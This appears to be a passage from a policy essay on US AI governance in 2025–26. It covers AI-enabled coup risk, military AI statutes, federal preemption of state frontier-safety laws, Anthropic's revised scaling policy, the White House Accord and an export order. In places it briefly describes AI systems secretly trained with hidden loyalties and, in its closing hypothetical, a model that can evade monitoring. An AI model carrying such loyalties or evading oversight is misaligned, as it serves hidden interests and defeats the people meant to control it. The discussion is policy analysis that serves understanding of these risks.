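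The third reply, that the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible, is the strongest, at least for surveillance. Congress wrote the main privacy statutes before AI made mass profiling cheap, so its silence is weak evidence of approval. A company that refuses to help in the meantime preserves a limit that used to exist in practice. That defence would weaken once Congress had debated the use and chosen to allow it, because the company could no longer say it was waiting for Congress to decide. It could still refuse on moral grounds.

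### Fewer people who can refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading many others to help. They describe three ways this could happen: leaders could build an AI workforce loyal to them personally, someone could secretly train a loyalty into AI systems that others then rely on, or a small group could have sole access to AI capabilities that help it plan a coup.

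Surveillance shows why staff numbers matter. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a population of about 16 million. Needing so many people made oppression expensive and meant that thousands of them might leak a file or stop cooperating, though it did not prevent oppression, because most did as they were told. A government that used a model to read messages and compile profiles would need far fewer staff.

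The argument is partly a forecast, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others. An army still needs people to maintain its vehicles and guard its buildings, and people must still catch the mistakes that today's models make. But an office that wants a list of protest organisers needs only a model, some data and a few willing officials.

Suppose a president wants such a list so that he can have the organisers detained before an election. A usage restriction might help if an official reported the breach to the developer. Otherwise, as with Claude Gov, the developer might never know. A model trained to refuse would be a more direct obstacle, a little like the analyst who says no. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to assist with coups. But under the D.C. Circuit's definition of manipulation, that training could count towards designating the developer a supply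 chain risk.

Trained refusals also give the developer power. A company that can train a model to refuse a president's unlawful order can also train it to refuse a lawful one, or to serve the company's own executives in secret. Outsiders may find it hard to tell these models apart. A developer's veto therefore adds another party whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs, but it does not protect the public from the developer.

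A developer gains more power if it can direct what the military does than if it can only refuse. A published refusal that outsiders can test gives it fairly little. The number of suppliers also matters. A sole supplier's refusal can stop the president's plan, but it can also stop legitimate operations. If there are eight suppliers, no single company can force concessions from the military by refusing, but the president can take his plan to whichever one will help. A veto that is safe to give a private company is therefore usually too weak to stop a determined government, unless every supplier must refuse the same thing.

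### What a statute could settle

Congress could impose the same limit on every model. A ban on using AI to track Americans without a warrant would apply to Claude, Grok and any model the Pentagon built itself, so the secretary could not avoid it by changing suppliers. It would also still apply if a company changed its policy. Officials would know the limit before they planned an operation, which would address Michael's complaint about having to ask a vendor for exceptions. If the president thought the limit was too strict, he would have to ask Congress to change it.

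A statute would still leave the executive to judge its own compliance in most cases. Under the Coons-Reed bill, for example, the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, would verify that the design of a new drone that chooses its own human targets allowed appropriate human judgment. Before troops used the drone, he would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he would not need the vice chairman's agreement. The 2023 directive, by contrast, requires several senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage.

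If nobody was going to monitor the drone continuously, the secretary could exempt it from these requirements by finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the defence committees, and the exemption would take effect unless any one of them objected within 30 days. The ban on killing without appropriate human judgment would still apply, but the Pentagon would be the first to decide what "appropriate" meant.

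Courts would probably review few of these decisions, because the people affected could rarely sue. Congress could make violations easier to discover, and MeriTalk describes another Senate bill that would give staff confidential ways to report misuse of AI and protect those who report it.

Under the Senate committee's text, the Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons work reliably against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can refuse the cut, but the office would still depend on the military services to give it realistic tests and honest data.

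## Federal action against state AI laws

Most of the binding duties that American law places specifically on developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, come from state statutes. Federal laws that apply to all companies, such as those against deceiving investors, also apply to these developers. But if Congress overrode the state statutes without replacing them, a developer that abandoned its published safety policy would probably break no law written to prevent that.

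### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

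Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law and gave it the same revenue threshold. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois legislators passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, in the first half of 2026. A proposed federal bill would displace all three. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal bill describes the three as closely related.

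These state laws are fairly modest checks. Neither California nor New York makes a developer get permission before it releases a model, and a developer that writes a weak plan and follows it may be in compliance. The laws are more useful against a company that publishes a strong plan and then ignores it because a rival is about to release a better model.

### The moratorium and the executive order

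In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. It would have blocked state rules without creating federal duties for developers. Many Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

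President Trump tried again in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would not override state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

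Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, so the order did not deter New York.

### Why an order cannot displace a state law

An executive order is only an instruction to federal officials. Unlike a federal statute, it can override a state statute only if Congress has given the president that power.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, and the justices held that the memorandum did not bind Texas. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made the same point about Trump's order, writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Trump's lawyers seem to have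 understood this, because the order does not declare any state law void.

Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Trump's order asked two agencies to try, including the Federal Communications Commission, which it told to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The commission would first have to show that a communications law gives it power over AI developers. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit rejected the commission's attempt to stop all states from regulating internet providers, a subject much closer to its usual work.

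The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. The administration argues that a state deceives consumers if it makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers. On 1 July 2026, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement taking that position. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the proposal focused on a Colorado law the state had already repealed.

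Even if the FTC is right about that kind of law, its theory hardly affects SB 53, because publishing a safety plan or reporting a stolen model does not change a model's answers.

### The claim about interstate commerce

Trump's order also accused states of regulating beyond their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

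This claim is difficult to make under the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down a law just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

SB 53 applies the same rules to a developer in Texas as to one in San Francisco, so a challenger would probably have to prove that the law's burden clearly exceeds its benefits. A judge would then have to weigh the cost of writing reports against a small chance of a catastrophe. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, several justices doubted that courts can make such comparisons.

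The claim would be stronger if two states imposed conflicting duties, so that no company could comply with both. The California and New York reporting deadlines don't conflict, since a developer can meet both by reporting within 72 hours.

### The claim about compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let a state require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, but they are more suspicious when the state makes the business express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation.

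A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it take a position on a disputed question, whether its model might cause a catastrophe. California could answer that the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and only has to disclose them. The duty to report incidents would be the easiest to defend, because the theft of a model is a fact. A published assessment of whether a model could escape human control involves much more judgment.

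This seems the most promising constitutional argument against the frontier laws, though it threatens some duties more than others. It relies on the same amendment that protected Anthropic from the Pentagon in Judge Lin's court, so that amendment could also weaken a state's check on the company.

### Conditions on federal grants

The federal government can also attach conditions to funding to get states to change their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Court held that Congress had left states no real choice when it threatened their existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

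Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband programme, which Congress created in 2021, from states with "onerous" AI laws. Those states would be ineligible for the money left over after they build their networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the programme. According to the order, fragmented AI regulation would slow the growth of applications that need fast networks, but a court might find that link too weak. The government's best answer is that the 2021 law gives the department some discretion over how states spend leftover money.

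The proposed condition on other grants could do more to weaken a state law. Agencies were to consider asking a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while receiving the money. If California accepted a three-year grant on those terms, SB 53 would remain law, but a developer could ignore its own safety plan during that period without paying a penalty.

### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

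The Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law was in Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law, passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring. xAI sued in April 2026, partly on free speech grounds, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April.

The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected to the law's duty to prevent unintentional harm to protected groups. For example, a hiring model that ranks applicants higher if they live near the office might reject more members of one race. The department said the law would push developers to take race into account and that it exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

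No court decided whether that was right. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to suspend the deadlines in the case. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

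The lawsuit was probably not the only reason Colorado retreated. Governor Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Still, the federal government gave the state another reason to retreat without having to win in court.

In August the department supported xAI again, in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point in a case it has not joined. Neither lawsuit tests a frontier safety law, and the equal protection argument from the Colorado case would be of little use against SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination.

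ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that a Super Intelligence Task Force, created in October, took over the staff and open cases of the department's AI task force, which was announced in January. Because it also coordinates prosecutions of criminals and foreign agents who misuse AI, it may give state laws less attention, though it can still sue over them. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the department or the FTC would obtain a court ruling before Congress acted.

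### A letter to Utah

In Utah, the White House opposed a state AI bill without filing a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had proposed the bill, which was much like SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

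A president can lawfully tell legislators what he thinks of a bill. The letter's exact effect is unclear because Utah's senators may have had other objections. Voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

### The preemption bills of 2026

Only Congress can clearly displace the state frontier AI laws. On 4 June, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main bargain as new federal duties for frontier developers in return for a three-year limit on state laws.

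DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bill's broad limit on state laws could preempt all three state frontier laws and others that place duties on developers. Charlie Bullock, the analyst who had doubted that either side had an easy case under the Defense Production Act, thought this made the bill "net-negative as written", though his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) also called it the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed. In mid-June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, which they expected technology companies to use in court against many other state measures.

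Obernolte and Trahan responded by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, was pleased with the narrower preemption, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

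| Law | Revenue and spending thresholds for a large developer | Maximum civil penalty | Start of main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model | One year after enactment |

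The federal duties are stronger than California's in several respects. Large developers would need an independent audit each year, and the largest would also have to give a federally licensed reviewer continuing access to their records. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce many of the duties.

But the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has some weaknesses as a replacement for state laws. Its preemption clause would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety plan. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California might have to stop enforcing its rules months before the federal ones began. The clause is narrower than the June draft, but it would last longer because it has no end date.

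The word "new" could also be disputed. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Courts might take years to decide, leaving developers unsure which rules to follow.

A new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would write the detailed requirements and license the reviewers. The under secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The bill requires the law to keep covering every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the under secretary would largely decide which developers those are. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. An administration with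 that view could leave the federal law in place but apply it weakly, and the states would no longer have the power to fill the gap.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep rules that protect the public more. It would also add duties for developers that use AI to help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

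The original bill has not become law. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and it will expire with this Congress in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which favours Trahan's version, but Trump could veto it.

### One standard or a federal floor

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, argues for a single standard, saying that differing state rules cost smaller companies most and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

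Some of this argument applies poorly to frontier laws. SB 53's main duties exempt small companies, and few businesses can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, Schruers gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep. That conflict is serious, but it mostly concerns child safety, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states.

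The case for national rules is stronger for catastrophic risk. A developer generally sells the same model in every state, so California's legislature can influence safety practices for people in other states, who can't vote for it. Federal officials also have classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that a state office lacks. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same audience that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to stopping the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

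The states' defenders reply that Congress has had years to act. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) describes a September letter in which 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety tests and incident reports without preempting state laws. Butler suggested that Congress adopt the strongest protections any state has written, so that companies would get consistent rules without the public losing anything.

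Having more than one enforcer matters most when the federal government has its own interest in a developer. A president whose military depends on one company's model may not want to fine that company for hiding a dangerous fault, but a state attorney general can still bring a case. State enforcement can also be abused, as an attorney general running for governor might sue an unpopular developer over a trivial mistake in a report. Courts can dismiss such a suit, but they usually cannot force a reluctant federal official to bring a well-founded one. This favours a federal minimum that states can exceed, provided Congress makes clear which state rules survive. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits, somebody would have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

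### Where the developers stand

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium and endorsed SB 53 that September. It said it preferred federal rules but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for them. A political group it partly funds also supports AI regulation.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on a single national approach. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of the burden of state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigns against a patchwork of state rules. In September 2026 OpenAI went much further than its voluntary proposal and called for mandatory national safety rules. That call alone does not show whether OpenAI would accept national rules as a minimum that states could exceed or would want them to replace state laws.

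xAI has fought state laws in court. CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, wants national consistency but was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. Large developers can probably afford to comply with both SB 53 and a similar federal law. They have more reason to resist a floor if they expect states to go further, for example by making a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

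## Voluntary safety commitments and federal oversight in 2026

California can fine a developer that ignores the safety plan it must publish, but developers can unilaterally withdraw safety promises that no statute requires. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In June, a federal order led the company to switch off its two newest models for about 18 days. In September, it joined five other companies in making a new set of voluntary promises, which the president also signed.

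### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The early versions consisted mainly of conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company called each set of protections an AI Safety Level and put the third, ASL-3, in place for some models in May 2025.

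Version 2.2, which took effect that month, set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections before they were ready. The company would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the danger was theft. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

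Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The company moved the most demanding future protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also set public goals for itself, which it will grade openly but which "are not hard commitments", and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

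A narrower promise to delay remains in an appendix and applies only to highly capable models. If Anthropic builds such a model and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of a catastrophe, it has promised to wait as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may go ahead if, for example, a careless rival is two months behind. If the decision rested largely on what rivals were doing, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy, would have to approve the risk report. But Anthropic itself judges how close its rivals are, and they have little reason to share that information.

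### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. If one pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a longer laboratory trial had not settled whether the risk was high. Some protections were also more than any single company could provide. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that developers could not yet secure a model's weights against the most capable states and would probably need help from national security agencies.

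Executives also talked about competition. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei described "commercial pressure" in a podcast interview and said strict safety measures made it harder to compete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but a developer can nearly always point to a less careful competitor. A promise that lapses when others race ahead gives the least protection during a race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. In his commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer thought any lab's commitments were worth much.

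An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, correctly replied that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. However, Anthropic did not claim in February that any rival had done so, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore used its general power to rewrite the policy, for which it only had to consult the trust and get the board's approval.

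Anthropic has since revised its policy repeatedly. Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions between April and May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Some changes tightened the policy, since the trust can now request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Another clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

### The date of the Hegseth meeting

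The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report, found it unclear whether the two events were related. Anthropic's published explanation does not mention the Pentagon. The company released the policy with a set of safety goals and its first risk report, and it could hardly have written all of this in response to a threat made that day. The earlier months of negotiation might have influenced the change, but there is no evidence that they did.

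The two disputes also concerned different documents. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons came from Anthropic's usage policy, and two days later Amodei publicly refused to give them up.

Anthropic did blame the government more generally, citing an "anti-regulatory political climate" and writing that talk of safety had made little progress at the federal level. It had hoped that its own thresholds would prompt governments to impose the same safeguards on all developers. When the federal government did not, Anthropic was left with a burdensome promise that its rivals had not made. If Anthropic was honest about its reasons, the federal government helped weaken a voluntary check by not passing a law, even without pressuring the company.

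### The White House Accord

Federal officials did eventually ask every leading developer for the same precautions, though not by law. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name Trump prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

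1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

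The one-page text creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves, although he called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors of very different quality and both claim to have complied. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, with no requirement to publish them or send them to the government. None of the four layers obliges a company to delay a model that fails its audit.

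Several of the Pentagon's other suppliers did not join the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

The Accord could still help with the problem that Anthropic described in February, because six competitors took on the same duties at once. A safety team that wants money for an audit can now tell its executives that the other five have promised one too. Anthropic has also promised that if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk from highly capable models, it will match their precautions and delay its own models until it can. But that condition includes competitors that never signed the Accord.

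### Carrying out the Accord

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The group first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that the group had agreed a "protocol and path" for ensuring that companies implement the Accord. The group also asked the president's science advisers to study risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats, and the control of models. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

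Executives met officials again in early December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The independent committee that oversees those teams was to meet by 31 January and assess compliance with the Accord. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the White House announced them before any of the deadlines had passed.

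As director of national intelligence, Clayton has little formal power over the developers. He coordinates the country's spy agencies and cannot fine a software company or withdraw its product. He can embarrass a company that misses a deadline, or ask the president and other agencies to act. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind one of the preemption bills, complained to CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

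### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The government had already acted much more forcefully against two Anthropic models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), officials ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and did so that day.

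The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The Commerce Department administers the main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff. If officials relied on that statute, Anthropic had fewer ways to challenge them than it had against Hegseth, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, but the company could still bring constitutional claims. It could also have argued that a customer who sends questions to a model on an American server receives only answers, so nobody has exported the model.

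Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that an order about foreign nationals caused every customer to lose access, including American businesses that the government had no stated reason to restrict.

Both models returned about 18 days after the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the redeployment as resolving the dispute, which also involved Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

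Officials may have had a good reason. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as well as a defender, and an explanation in a letter might reveal a weakness. Speed also matters if someone has found a way around a model's safeguards. But Anthropic had no chance to correct a mistake before it lost its customers, and outsiders could not tell whether the danger was serious or the order was too broad. The power to halt a dangerous model quickly is worth having. A statute could set the level of danger that justifies such an order and require officials to explain it soon afterwards, to a judge in private if necessary.

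### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal body with the most relevant expertise has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. Its staff tested advanced models and wrote guidance, but they depended on developers' cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give them access to new models.

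In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. He presented the change as a break with regulation that had held back innovators. The centre would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements, but it would also assess foreign rivals' models and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. These tasks can conflict, because a tester who finds a serious fault in an American model has to report it, while a colleague may be telling a foreign government that the model doesn't need regulation.

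Only the professional standards of its staff give the centre any independence from the White House. Its director answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, and Lutnick changed its mission without a new law. The Commerce Department also administers export controls, so a developer thinking of refusing a voluntary test has to consider what else the department could do to its product.

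In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that order with the Accord, in which the White House appeared to turn back towards self-policing. Government testers can see classified threat intelligence that commercial auditors usually can't, so replacing government testing with private audits would be a loss.

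### The Federal Trade Commission after *Slaughter*

The FTC has the legal power to demand documents and bring cases against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. On 30 September, the day after the Accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

These powers could give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the commission could treat the statement as deception. It would have a much weaker case over the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company openly said it would no longer pause, so carrying on would not deceive anyone.

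Congress designed the commission to be independent of the president. It has five seats, and commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. In letters quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". One of the two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the district court, and the administration took the case to the Supreme Court.

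The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the justices voted 6 to 3 to strike down the Federal Trade Commission's for-cause removal protection and overrule the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

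The ruling has a democratic rationale, because voters can hold a president responsible for what his officials do. But it also lets Trump dismiss a commissioner for opening an AI case or for refusing to open one. Courts provide some protection against the commission, since it must eventually defend any case it brings. They provide less protection when the commission quietly drops an investigation, and a company may spend a lot of money answering document requests even if no case follows.

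The Supreme Court let Trump fire an FTC member but not a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Clayton has named the Federal Reserve's way of managing risk as a model for AI, but his own force lacks similar protection because the president can remove any of its leading members at will.

### Customer, promoter, investigator and overseer

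Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the group's reported charter, which brings together officials with very different interests in AI companies.

| Official | Role in the force | Other role affecting AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | Oversees intelligence agencies, some of which use AI models |
| Andrew Ferguson | Vice chair | Chairs the FTC, which is investigating developers |
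| Emil Michael | Vice chair | Negotiated the Pentagon's AI contracts and wrote the risk memorandum on Anthropic |
| Scott Kupor | Vice chair | Heads the Office of Personnel Management, which blocked Claude after Trump's order |
| Pete Hegseth | Member | Signed the designations of Anthropic |

Trump also tasked the force with keeping America ahead in AI, so its members have to promote the companies whose promises they supervise.

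Suppose an auditor working for one of the Pentagon's suppliers finds that the supplier's model can evade monitoring, and the company's board tells the force. Michael would have to ask whether the military should stop using the model, perhaps in the middle of an operation. He might reasonably prefer that the company fix the problem quietly. Ferguson might see a possible case against the company, because it had told customers that its monitoring worked. But he would be weighing that case while serving with Michael, who represents the customer, under a chairman responsible for keeping America in the lead. The president could dismiss any of the three.

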